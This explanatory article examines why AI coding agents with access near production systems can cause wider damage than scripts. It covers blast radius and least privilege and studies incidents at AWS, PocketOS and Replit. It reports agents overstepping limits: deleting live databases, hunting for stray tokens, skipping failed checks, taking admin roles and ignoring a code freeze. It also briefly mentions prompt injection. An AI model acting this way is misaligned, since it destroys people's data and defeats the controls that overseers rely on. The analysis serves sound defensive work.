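# AI agents with access near production systems: why damage can spread further than with ordinary developer tools, and how organisations limit it

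## What production-adjacent access means, and how blast radius is defined

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can choose and carry out actions as well as write text. Companies use agents to fix bugs, run tests, change cloud settings and investigate outages, which requires access to real computers. The computers engineers use to build a service tend to be closely connected to production, the live systems and data that customers depend on. Production-adjacent access is access to systems outside production that hold credentials, data, network routes or logged-in sessions leading to it.

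People disagree about whether an AI agent with production-adjacent access puts more at risk than an ordinary developer tool with the same permissions. The argument depends on a few terms from computer security, several of which are decades older than AI agents.

### How an agent acts

An agent has two parts. The model takes in text and produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, sends text to the model, runs the tools and feeds the results back. Anthropic, in *How Claude Code works*, the documentation of its coding agent, gives the example of a developer who types "fix the failing tests". The loop then goes roughly like this:

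1. The harness sends the model the developer's request and a description of the available tools.
2. The model replies with a request to run the test suite.
3. The harness runs that command on the developer's machine and adds the output, error messages included, to the text so far.
4. The harness sends the longer text back to the model, which now asks to search for the relevant source files.
5. Further rounds read those files, edit them and run the tests again.

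In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI describes much the same cycle for its coding agent and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. In OpenAI's account, the cycle ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user. Each step depends on what the previous one returned, so nobody has written the sequence in advance. Each command runs as an ordinary process on some computer, with that process's permissions.

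An agent's tools limit what it can do. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, distinguishes between tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that take action. An agent that can only read data has limited direct impact. General-purpose tools, such as browser control or the ability to run any code, widen the range of possible actions the most because they aren't restricted to a fixed set of tasks.

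### An example company

Fernhill, an invented company of twelve people, sells appointment-booking software to dental clinics. Its production system is a website and a live database of real patients' appointments. Its engineers first test changes in staging, a copy of the system with fictional patients. The code is in a repository, a shared store that keeps every version of every file. When an engineer merges a change into the main version of the code, a program called a deployment pipeline tests the change and installs it on the live website.

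A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system that the holder may act. Its scope is the set of resources and operations it permits. One Fernhill engineer keeps a cloud token in a settings file on a laptop. The engineer created it for routine work on staging, but its scope covers the company's whole cloud account. The engineer's browser also has a session, meaning that it is logged in, with the cloud provider's control panel. The browser sends a cookie with every request, so the control panel treats any click as the engineer's own.

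| Part of Fernhill's setup | What it holds | What opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Code repository | The software and the pipeline's instructions | A key on the engineer's laptop |
| Staging database | Fictional patients | The cloud token, or a staging password |
| Live database | Real appointments | The cloud token, or the live website's own password |
| Cloud account | Both databases, the web servers and the backups | The cloud token, or the browser session |
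| Backups | Nightly copies of the live database | The cloud token, or the browser session |
| Laptop and browser | The key, the token and the session cookie | The engineer's login |

### Four routes to production

Staging systems are the first route. They are built to resemble production, and can use the same passwords and network connections and hold copies of real data. At Fernhill, the staging and production databases also share a cloud account, so a token issued for one can easily work on the other.

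Cloud roles and deployment pipelines are another form of production-adjacent access. A role is a named set of permissions a program takes on when it runs. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, describes the trade-off Microsoft faced with its Azure SRE Agent: human review improves safety but limits autonomy, while standing credentials, which stay valid between tasks, preserve autonomy but increase risk. Pipelines are a less visible path to production. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, calls them a mechanism of privilege amplification. The agent may run in a sandbox, an enforced boundary on the files, programs and network a process can reach, but the pipeline it starts runs elsewhere, often with production credentials and permission to deploy.

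An agent that controls a logged-in browser needs no password or token of its own. The browser sends the engineer's session cookie with the agent's requests, so the website treats them as the engineer's.

The last route is the engineer's own machine, which contains parts of the other three. Anthropic's documentation describes its agent's reach on a laptop this way: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Permission settings determine which commands the agent may run without asking first.

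An agent can combine several kinds of access in a single task. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) lists nine kinds of resource that an agent may affect, including files, the command line, browser sessions, credentials, cloud resources, and code repositories with their pipelines. In the paper's example, a coding agent may write a file, run a command, access a repository and start a deployment in one workflow.

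### Blast radius

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) defines blast radius as the resources one mistake or compromise can reach, and the effects it can have, before going further requires a new authorisation decision. An agent's blast radius depends on its effective capabilities: credentials, file permissions, network routes, tools, delegated tokens, and services that will act on its behalf. An agent on the Fernhill engineer's laptop can use the cloud token, change the engineer's files, connect to both databases, and run commands. It also has access to a pipeline that will install whatever reaches the main version of the code.

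An inventory would most easily leave out the pipeline. Jarmak warns that a list of the tools named in the agent's prompt will miss this kind of indirect authority. An agent that cannot delete a backup might still take on a backup administrator's role, edit the policy that forbids the deletion, find a stored administrator's token, or use an unrestricted helper service to delete it.

Suppose Fernhill logs the browser out and replaces the laptop's token with one that covers only the staging database. The agent can no longer delete the live database directly, but it can still merge code. A faulty change that erases appointments would run on the live website with the website's own password, so the live data remains inside the blast radius. If Fernhill makes the pipeline wait for a colleague's approval, that approval is a new authorisation decision and the radius stops there. The definition treats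 the approval as a boundary even if the colleague reads the change carelessly, so a small radius is not proof of safety.

Blast radius does not account for how likely an accident is, unlike expected harm, which weighs damage by its probability. It does include disclosure. Jarmak points out that an identity that can only read data cannot change anything, but whatever it reads may leave through the model's output. *Bounded Agents* (2026) offers a formal variant that assigns each resource a number between 0 and 1. A resource falls within an agent's radius only if the agent has permission to use it and enough of a fixed budget left.

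A related term is failure domain, a set of resources that one fault or one credential can destroy together. Fernhill's live database and its backups share a failure domain because the original cloud token can delete both, even though they look separate on a diagram. Jarmak draws this point from a practitioner's spring 2026 report, in which an agent deleted a production database using credentials that also reached its backups.

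Adding a rule to the agent's instructions, such as "never touch the live database", doesn't shrink the blast radius. The harness sends the rule to the model as part of the prompt, which can make a harmful command less likely, and Jarmak grants that better prompting is useful for this reason. But when a command reaches the cloud provider, the provider checks the token that came with it, not the prompt, and the rule doesn't change what that token permits.

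Anthropic's documentation also distinguishes instructions from enforced rules. Claude Code reads a file of standing instructions at the start of each session, which Anthropic says the model treats "as context, not enforced configuration". The harness enforces permission rules, according to Anthropic, while instructions only shape what the model tries to do. When a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic warns that this can lose instructions from early in the conversation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, concludes that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, and enforce security outside the model.

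### Least privilege, ambient authority and the confused deputy

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, set out eight design principles for such enforcement. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, since fewer programs could have misused the privilege. Jarmak's version for agents adds that an agent should have a permission only for as long as the current task needs it.

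The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to most software. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with phone apps, which perform a fixed set of tasks, so the developer can list the necessary permissions once and the user can approve them at installation. An agent receives its task in ordinary language, and the task may change as the work proceeds. If a Fernhill engineer asks an agent to find out why bookings fail on Mondays, nobody knows at the start whether it will need to check the logs, the database or the server settings. Too little access can also cause problems. Jarmak cites one organisation's account of a year of internal deployments, in which overly narrow permissions left agents reasoning from an incomplete view of the system.

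The easy way to run an agent is to start it under the engineer's own account and let it use whatever that account can access. This gives the agent what *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls ambient authority, meaning authority that a user exercises without selecting it. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file without presenting a credential, and Unix allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under.

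Goel describes how agents pick up ambient authority from their surroundings through passwords in environment variables (settings that every program started in the same place can read), network access and the right to run commands. Goel tested this with a simple agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In all ten runs of one scenario, the agent went beyond its task by reaching secrets in environment variables, which it could do without breaking into anything. In another scenario, it used the command line in four of ten runs, although reading and writing files would have been enough. Ten runs of a minimal agent on a model from 2025 can't establish how often this happens in real deployments.

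Ambient authority can also pass from one person to another. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a governance professional in healthcare worries that an employee with access to patient records could create an agent and share it with a colleague who lacks that access. The colleague could then get the records by asking the agent.

An older name for a program in this position is the confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate power. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* traces the name to an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging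 output. When a user named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the bills.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence to write in the directory, and Hardy attributed the fault to its inability to keep them apart. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because other files were also sensitive and some users might have good reason to write in that directory. Hardy proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a resource and authorise its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

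A Fernhill agent that reads customers' support tickets is in a similar position. It acts with the engineer's authority but reads text from people who have none. If the agent treats a sentence in a ticket as an instruction, which is called prompt injection, the sender can use the engineer's permissions. The user at Tymshare could exploit only a file name, while an agent may follow instructions in any text it reads.

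### Ordinary developer tools as the baseline

Hardy's deputy was a developer tool, so excess authority is not unique to agents. A fair comparison has to start with the tools that a company like Fernhill already runs. An editor plug-in suggests code as the engineer types, and the engineer accepts or deletes each suggestion. Anthropic contrasts its agent with inline assistants of this kind, which only see the current file. A test runner executes tests that engineers wrote, and it can damage real data if one of them contains the live database's password by mistake. A deployment script installs new versions of the software. It needs a production credential to do this, and one wrong line can take down the website.

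By Jarmak's definition, the deployment script may well have a larger blast radius than the agent. The plug-in and the test runner, if they run unrestricted under the engineer's account, have the same ambient authority as an agent on the same laptop. The agent differs from these tools because it composes its commands during the run, partly from whatever it has just read. Engineers write the deployment script's commands in advance, review them, try them in staging and then run the same commands each time.

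## Why the same permission can risk more with an agent than with a script

A deployment script can be fairly safe to run even if its credential could destroy a company's entire cloud account, because its fixed commands use little of what the credential allows. An agent with the same credential can attempt any operation the credential allows, and can also try other credentials it finds while it works. This is the main argument that a broad permission becomes more dangerous when an agent holds it.

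The cloud provider runs the same checks on an agent as on a script, but the agent is likely to use more of what the permission allows.

### Permissions that a script never uses

Suppose Fernhill refreshes its staging database every Sunday night with a short script, which empties the database and loads a new set of fictional patients. The script uses the engineer's cloud token, which also covers the live database, the web servers and the backups. In a year of runs it has never touched a backup, because none of its commands deals with backups. One Sunday the script fails because the cloud account has reached its storage limit. It prints an error and stops, and an engineer reads the message on Monday.

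Suppose an agent does the same job with the same token. The harness passes the error message to the model, which proposes something else to try. Raising the storage limit would be a sensible fix. Deleting old files to free up space could be a disaster if the agent picks the nightly backups. The agent might also try to replace the staging database and delete the wrong one from a list of similar names. The token permits all of these actions, and nobody at Fernhill has decided which ones the agent should use.

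Agents are useful largely because they try another approach after an error, and this usually does no harm. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several cases from an internal log in which the company's agent went too far. In one, the agent hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. In another, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, so the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check. The log also includes attempts to run migrations, which change how a database is organised, on a production database. A script would have stopped at the authentication error or the failed check unless its author had written a way around it.

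An agent can also seek more authority than its task needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing data but chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check caught the mismatch.

Anthropic separates two innocent causes of such behaviour. An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges how much its action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy. It is overeager when it understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find. The first problem can also occur with a script, if an engineer puts the wrong database name in a settings file, but it's hard to see how a script with fixed commands could be overeager.

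*SNARE* (2026), an automated search for situations where coding agents exceed their instructions, includes an ordinary data-migration task. All four combinations of agent and model exposed production credentials while doing it. They could have stayed within their instructions by referring to the credentials only through environment variables. *SNARE* directs its runs towards situations that produce overeager behaviour, so this result is better evidence that the behaviour can happen than of how often it does.

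A single permission can also have very different uses. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, gives the example of permission to read email, which an agent could use to summarise meeting notes or to find password-reset links. The survey also discusses December 2025 reports about the Doubao AI phone, whose built-in agent had permission to simulate screen taps. Users asked it to grab tickets in flash sales, and it tapped so quickly that services including WeChat and Alipay took it for a bot and froze many accounts. A ticket-buying script could cause the same trouble, but its author would have chosen the tapping speed.

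Outsiders can also steer an agent with text that it reads. Like scripts, agents often work unattended and faster than anyone can follow, but engineers can find out what a script will do by reading it first.

### Blast radius as a graph

One way to work out a blast radius is to draw the permissions as a graph, with a node for each person, program and resource. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an arrow from one node to another means that the first has permission to access or influence the second. For example, an arrow connects a user to their own calendar, but not to a colleague's. The agent is also a node, with arrows to the resources it can reach on behalf of users. Shi and colleagues, drawing on earlier graph-based work, describe the blast radius as every resource a user or program can access in such a graph.

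Arrows can form chains. On the Fernhill laptop, one arrow leads from the engineer's account to a settings file, another from the file to the cloud token inside it, and a third from the token to the live database. Jarmak recommends following every chain to the resources at its end.

Suppose the refresh script and the agent both run on the laptop under the engineer's account. The table shows what each could affect during the Sunday refresh, assuming nobody has tampered with the script.

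| Resource | Path through the graph | Refresh script | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging database | Cloud token | Yes, on every run | Yes |
| Live database | Cloud token | Only if someone enters the wrong database name | Yes |
| Backups | Cloud token | No | Yes |
| Web servers | Cloud token | No | Yes |
| Code repository and pipeline | Repository key stored on the laptop | No | Yes, if it finds and uses the key |

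The script and the agent run under the same account and can read the same files, so the same paths are open to both. By Jarmak's definition, they have the same blast radius. An attacker who edited the script could use the token to delete the backups, and the cloud provider would allow it. The script reaches less in practice only because its commands follow one path, whereas the agent may follow any of them and may choose a different one each time.

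An agent that replaces a script and has the same account, credentials and network access has the same blast radius, but its routine runs are more likely to use access that the script had and didn't use. The blast radius can also grow if a company gives the agent access that the script never had, such as a general-purpose command line or a logged-in browser.

Stray credentials also weaken a guarantee that companies might otherwise rely on. *Bounded Agents* shows that when one agent delegates work to another and passes on only part of its own scope, the second agent's maximum blast radius always fits within the first's. An attacker who takes over the second agent can then do damage only within the scope that agent received. A repository key in a readable file gets around this limit, because the repository will accept the key even though nobody delegated it to the agent.

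Shi and colleagues go further and claim that no one can reliably predict whether an agent will misuse its permissions. To prove this, they suppose there is a perfect checker that can tell whether any given agent will ever take a forbidden action. They then construct an agent that simulates another program and deletes a protected directory only if that program eventually stops. The checker would have to determine whether the program stops, and no method can do that for every program, a classic result in computer science known as the halting problem.

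The proof is less useful for telling agents apart from scripts, because the halting problem concerns ordinary programs, and no checker can predict every possible script either. But Fernhill only needs to check one script with a few commands, which an engineer can read in a minute, whereas an agent has no finished list of commands to read before it starts. The theorem also doesn't rule out enforcement, because a database can refuse a token that lacks permission without predicting anything about the program that sent it.

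### Estimating expected harm

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, combine blast radius with the probability of an accident by adapting a formula that banks use for loans. A bank estimates its expected loss by multiplying the probability that a borrower defaults, the share of the debt it would lose, and the amount outstanding. The version for agents is:

EH ≈ PHA × SGH × BR

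- EH is the expected harm from one task.
- PHA is the probability that the agent takes at least one harmful action during the task.
- SGH is the severity of the harm if it happens, after allowing for recovery.
- BR is the blast radius, measured as an amount such as the number of records or accounts within reach.

The multiplication only works if severity means the loss per record or account. Nagaraj and Lee reduce this loss by a recovery factor, which is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. If Fernhill noticed 80% of deletions in time and could restore the data in 90% of those cases, the recovery factor would be 0.72, and on average 28% of the original loss would remain.

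They calculate the first term from the hazard, h, which is the chance that any one step is harmful, and the number of steps, T:

PHA = 1 − (1 − h)^T

If each step has a chance h of doing harm, the chance that all T steps are harmless is (1 − h)^T, so the chance that at least one does harm is 1 − (1 − h)^T.

Suppose h is 0.0005, or one harmful action in every 2,000 steps. This figure is illustrative because nobody has measured a hazard that applies to agents in general.

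| Steps in the task | Chance of at least one harmful action |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0% |
| 40 | 2.0% |
| 400 | 18% |
| 800 | 33% |

A small bug fix might take 20 steps. A long task could plausibly take several hundred, since OpenAI has said its coding agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn. An error rate that looks negligible for a single step can therefore become substantial over a long unattended run. If an engineer checks the log every 20 steps, the 800-step figure is still 33%, because the engineer sees each action only after it has happened, but the checks might improve the chance of recovery.

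Doubling the number of steps less than doubles this probability. Going from 20 steps to 40 raises it by slightly less than a factor of two, and going from 400 to 800 raises it by a factor of about 1.8. Nagaraj and Lee are therefore wrong to write that doubling the steps raises it "super-linearly" when h is small, meaning that it more than doubles. The curve is almost straight at first and then flattens, since a probability can't exceed 100%. Longer tasks are still riskier, but each extra step adds a little less risk than the one before.

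The formula also assumes that the steps are independent and equally hazardous. But agents build each step on the results of earlier ones, so errors are likely to cluster. An agent that mistakes the live database for staging may take several harmful actions in a row. Suppose that nine runs in ten are completely safe and the tenth has a hazard of 0.005 per step. The average hazard is still 0.0005, but the chance that a 400-step run does any harm falls from 18% to about 9%. The average number of harmful actions per run stays at 0.2, so the runs that do harm contain more harmful actions on average. The hazard could also rise during a run, for example if the harness shortens the conversation and loses an early instruction.

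If a weekly refresh script has worked 52 times and nothing around it has changed, it will probably work the next time, because it will run the same commands. Fifty-two good runs by an agent are weaker evidence that the next one will work, because the agent may run different commands.

Multiplying the three averages can also understate the danger. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attack may make harmful actions more likely, recovery harder and the reach wider at once. In their simulation of 500,000 customer-service sessions, with an attack in about 3% of them, multiplying the averages gave an expected financial loss of $838 per session, while the true average was $1,775. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the direction of the error matters more than its size.

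Banks count part of a customer's unused credit limit as exposure, because customers tend to draw on it when they are in trouble. Nagaraj and Lee treat unused permissions the same way. On that view, Fernhill's token exposes the backups even while the only program using it is the refresh script, which never touches them.

### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

An outage at Amazon in December 2025 led to a public argument over the role of Kiro, the company's own coding agent, and whether agents are different from other tools. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, use to track their spending.

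GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* summarises the account that the Financial Times published in February 2026. Four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December. They said engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and the agent had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Several employees said this was the second disruption in recent months to involve Amazon's AI tools.

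In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same issue could occur with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". The company said the event had affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions, had not touched computing, storage or databases, and had prompted no customer inquiries. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default, and that the engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected", which the spokesperson called "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

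The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon accepted that AI tools played some part when it said it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. Amazon called the interruption brief, but its rebuttal gave no duration to compare with the reported 13 hours. Its denial of a second event turned out to apply only to AWS, as the spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

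The facts Amazon cites are good evidence that the role was too broad, since a narrower one would have blocked the change regardless of who or what requested it. They also show that the damage was limited. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon's AWS Shows Signs of Weakness as Rivals Charge Ahead* (2025) describes an AWS outage two months earlier that disrupted hundreds of companies and consumer apps. Losing a spending tool in one region was minor by comparison.

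Even so, the agent may have made a difference. The claim that the same thing could occur with any developer tool is probably correct, but it concerns only what the permissions allowed. Whether another tool would have deleted the environment depends on the commands it would have run. An ordinary deployment script with that role would have done so only if someone had written a command to delete it. Some standard tools for managing cloud infrastructure do delete and recreate resources, which supports Amazon's case, although they commonly show the engineer a plan first.

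The Financial Times account, if accurate, illustrates how an agent can make an existing permission riskier. The role already allowed someone to delete the environment, but that permission went unused until the agent acted on it. The account relies on anonymous sources and doesn't show that agents make such mistakes more often than engineers do. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it. The AI Incident Database's public record of the case, *Incident 1442* (2026), presents the agent's involvement as an allegation and includes Amazon's denial.

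Kiro requests authorisation by default, but it is also unclear whether the engineer approved the deletion or had configured the agent to act without asking. Approval would make this partly a failure of human review, while a changed configuration would better fit the senior employee's description. Amazon later required peer review for production access, which suggests that engineers could previously get that access without a colleague's approval. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, "AI or not".

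Amazon made a similar argument in March 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported on a meeting the company held about a series of incidents. Amazon said that only one had involved AI, and that its systems had let a user error have "broader impact than it should have". Internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and CNBC reported that the reference was removed before the meeting. Amazon's explanation addresses how far an error could spread but leaves open what caused it.

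### How often harm happens and how far it can reach

Amazon's broader objection is serious, because people and scripts with administrator rights also cause disasters. The Tymshare compiler overwrote its company's bills decades before AI agents existed. In 2025 someone placed a malicious prompt in Amazon Q, another of Amazon's AI coding tools. According to TechTarget, AWS traced the problem to a GitHub token with an inappropriate scope in the project's build configuration, so the excess permission belonged to an ordinary build system and not to the AI tool.

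The argument is harder to make when an agent is compared with a human engineer instead of a script. Engineers also make up commands as they go along, look for workarounds and find passwords in old files, and they can carry out at least as wide a range of operations as an agent. But an engineer may know things that no file records, such as which old snapshots are the only backups, and is likely to ask a colleague before deleting something unfamiliar.

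Agents might still make fewer mistakes per task than the people they work for. If so, giving an agent the engineer's token could reduce expected harm without changing the blast radius. Existing tests don't establish whether agents make fewer mistakes than people, but they show how much the frequency of mistakes can vary.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on harmless requests in about 7,500 runs. One request was to tidy up a folder with five files, including an old-looking file that held the only copy of some production credentials. Three of the four agents deleted that file. Across the benchmark, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI exceeded their authority in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the underlying model. The figure for OpenHands, which stops to ask whether it should continue, was 0.2% to 4.5%.

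How often an agent overstepped depended heavily on the software around the model and also on the wording of the request. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. In a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what the user had authorised, but its rate of overstepping was 17.1% without that passage. The formula therefore can't use a single hazard for all AI agents, or even for one model.

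Qu and colleagues built each scenario around a trap and kept only those that could distinguish cautious from overeager behaviour. Their rates are useful for comparing agents, but everyday work probably contains fewer traps. They didn't test engineers, so the results can't show whether agents or engineers err more often. Anthropic looked for serious unintended harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 and found it in 2.4% of those using automated checks and 6.3% of those using manual approval. But the sample contained only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, so the rate among all sessions is probably much lower.

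An agent that performs better at its task isn't necessarily safer. Jarmak cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which agents attempted 328 tasks with deliberately added risks. In about 66% of 6,560 trials, the agent completed its task and also did something the researchers had defined in advance as unsafe. A company that counted only completed tasks would have recorded these trials as successes.

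Greater use can offset a lower error rate. If an agent causes harm half as often per task as an engineer, but the company gives it four times as many tasks, it causes twice as many harmful incidents. A more careful model makes harm less likely on each task, but the agent's permissions still allow an incident to spread just as far. A token with narrower permissions limits that spread, even if the model is just as error-prone. Anthropic similarly distinguishes between supervising what an agent does and limiting what it is able to do, and notes that any defence based on probability will sometimes fail.

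Expected harm can hide this difference. Suppose Fernhill's refresh script causes harm in one run out of 100 and ruins one resource each time. The agent causes harm in only one run out of 500, but ruins all five resources in the table above. Both ruin an average of 0.01 resources per run, but Fernhill can recover from the script's failure by reloading some fictional patients, whereas the agent's failure destroys the live database and the backups needed to restore it.

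## How a task in a test environment reaches live data

Fernhill fills its staging database with fictional patients so that a mistake there does no harm. This protects the live database only if nothing in staging gives access to production. In several incidents in 2025 and 2026, an agent doing routine work destroyed live data because the test environment was connected to production, sometimes in a way the agent's users didn't know about.

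### How staging connects to production

If an agent's credential covers the live database, the agent can run commands on it even during a task labelled "staging", because the label doesn't change what the credential permits.

The simplest connection is a token that works in both environments, like the one on the Fernhill laptop. Engineers don't always choose such a broad token on purpose. Some services don't offer narrower tokens, and others make the broadest kind the easiest to create. An engineer may think of a token as "the one for web addresses" when it can delete everything in the account.

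Live credentials also end up in the settings of test tools. This is especially dangerous with database tools, because some of them routinely erase databases. Prisma, a tool for changing how a database is organised, can try out changes on a "shadow" database, which it treats as disposable. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* records a developer's report that a Claude Opus 5 agent, while repairing a personal project's database on 28 July 2026, gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables. The developer had given the agent access to production, and later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The same command would have been harmless if the agent had held only the address and password of a test database.

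Prisma, the company that makes the tool, describes a similar case in which a request about a single field ended with 87 deleted tables. A settings file pointed to the production database, and the tool did not check for this. Warnings may not help much, because when the tool needs confirmation and nobody is there to give it, the error message includes the option that skips the question. An agent can then add that option and try again.

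Staging and production may share a cloud account, as they do at Fernhill. Separate accounts would normally need separate credentials, so a command run with staging credentials would fail if it named a production database by mistake. That protection disappears if an engineer keeps both credentials where the agent can read them.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent deleted the company's live database while working on a task in its staging environment. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

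The two most detailed accounts come from people with something to defend. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted on X the next day, blamed Cursor and the company's cloud provider, Railway. Railway replied through an employee, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. They disagree about Railway's tokens and backups, but their accounts of the deletion fit together:

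1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services.
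4. It sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, which it named by an identification number. The volume belonged to production.
5. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared too, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. Neither account explains how the agent came to use the production volume's number. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard could undo it for 48 hours, but a deletion request sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to those requests.

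Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that customers could create a token for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and could limit a project token to a single environment. They could also grant specific permissions to outside apps. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab conceded that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice of scope obvious.

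Crane was therefore wrong that every token had to be all-powerful, but Railway's reply doesn't fully answer the complaint. Workspace and project tokens limit where a program can act, but Abdelwahab doesn't say that they limit what it can do there. A staging token would have stopped the agent, but it presumably couldn't have managed the domains of live services. A project token for production could have managed those domains, but it might also have been able to delete the production volume.

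If the token had only been able to manage domains, Railway would have refused the request even though the agent had found the file. As in the dispute over Amazon's Kiro, the token's permissions were broader than the people using it expected.

Abdelwahab also points out that Railway handled the request as it would have handled one from a deployment script. This supports Amazon's argument about permissions, although a script for managing domains would never have used the token to delete a volume.

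### What PocketOS recovered

Reports of the damage differ mainly because the first ones came before the recovery. On Saturday 25 April, Crane wrote that PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. Every reservation made after that backup was missing, and rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover anything newer.

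On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, includes confirmation from both sides. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC that the restoration took 30 minutes once the company was in touch with Crane. Including the wait before that, PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) dates Crane's announcement to Monday 27 April, which may reflect a different time zone. Abdelwahab's statement, published that Tuesday, says the customer has "all their data" back.

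The agent's request evidently did not destroy every backup, although PocketOS had good reason to think it had. Crane quoted a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab said the request had made the backups "look unavailable", and that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site. It is unclear from Railway's statements which copy the company used to restore the data.

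Several later summaries are wrong or incomplete. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in its incident tracker, reports significant data loss but omits the recovery. Smith's *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) says that the agent found an AWS key. Crane and Abdelwahab both describe a Railway token, and their argument about its scope would make no sense for an AWS key.

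### Replit's single database

The PocketOS agent had to find a credential before it could do any damage. An agent made by Replit, whose customers build apps by describing them in ordinary language, already had access to a live database. In July 2025, it deleted the data of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses.

Replit used one database for both testing and live use. SaaStr's team had assumed there were two, so they thought work in the preview version couldn't affect real records. After some of its queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands on the database. SaaStr reported losing 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

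Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the code. SaaStr says it repeated this instruction many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr found that Replit had no way to enforce one. Even an enforced freeze might not have saved the records, because a program can delete data without changing any code.

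A separate development database with its own password would have stopped this deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged this in a post that SFist (2025) reproduced: "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database." He called this unacceptable and said Replit had begun separating the two databases automatically. According to SaaStr, the agent now works on the development database by default, and Replit promised to move existing apps to this setup. Replit also announced a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them, though SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze.

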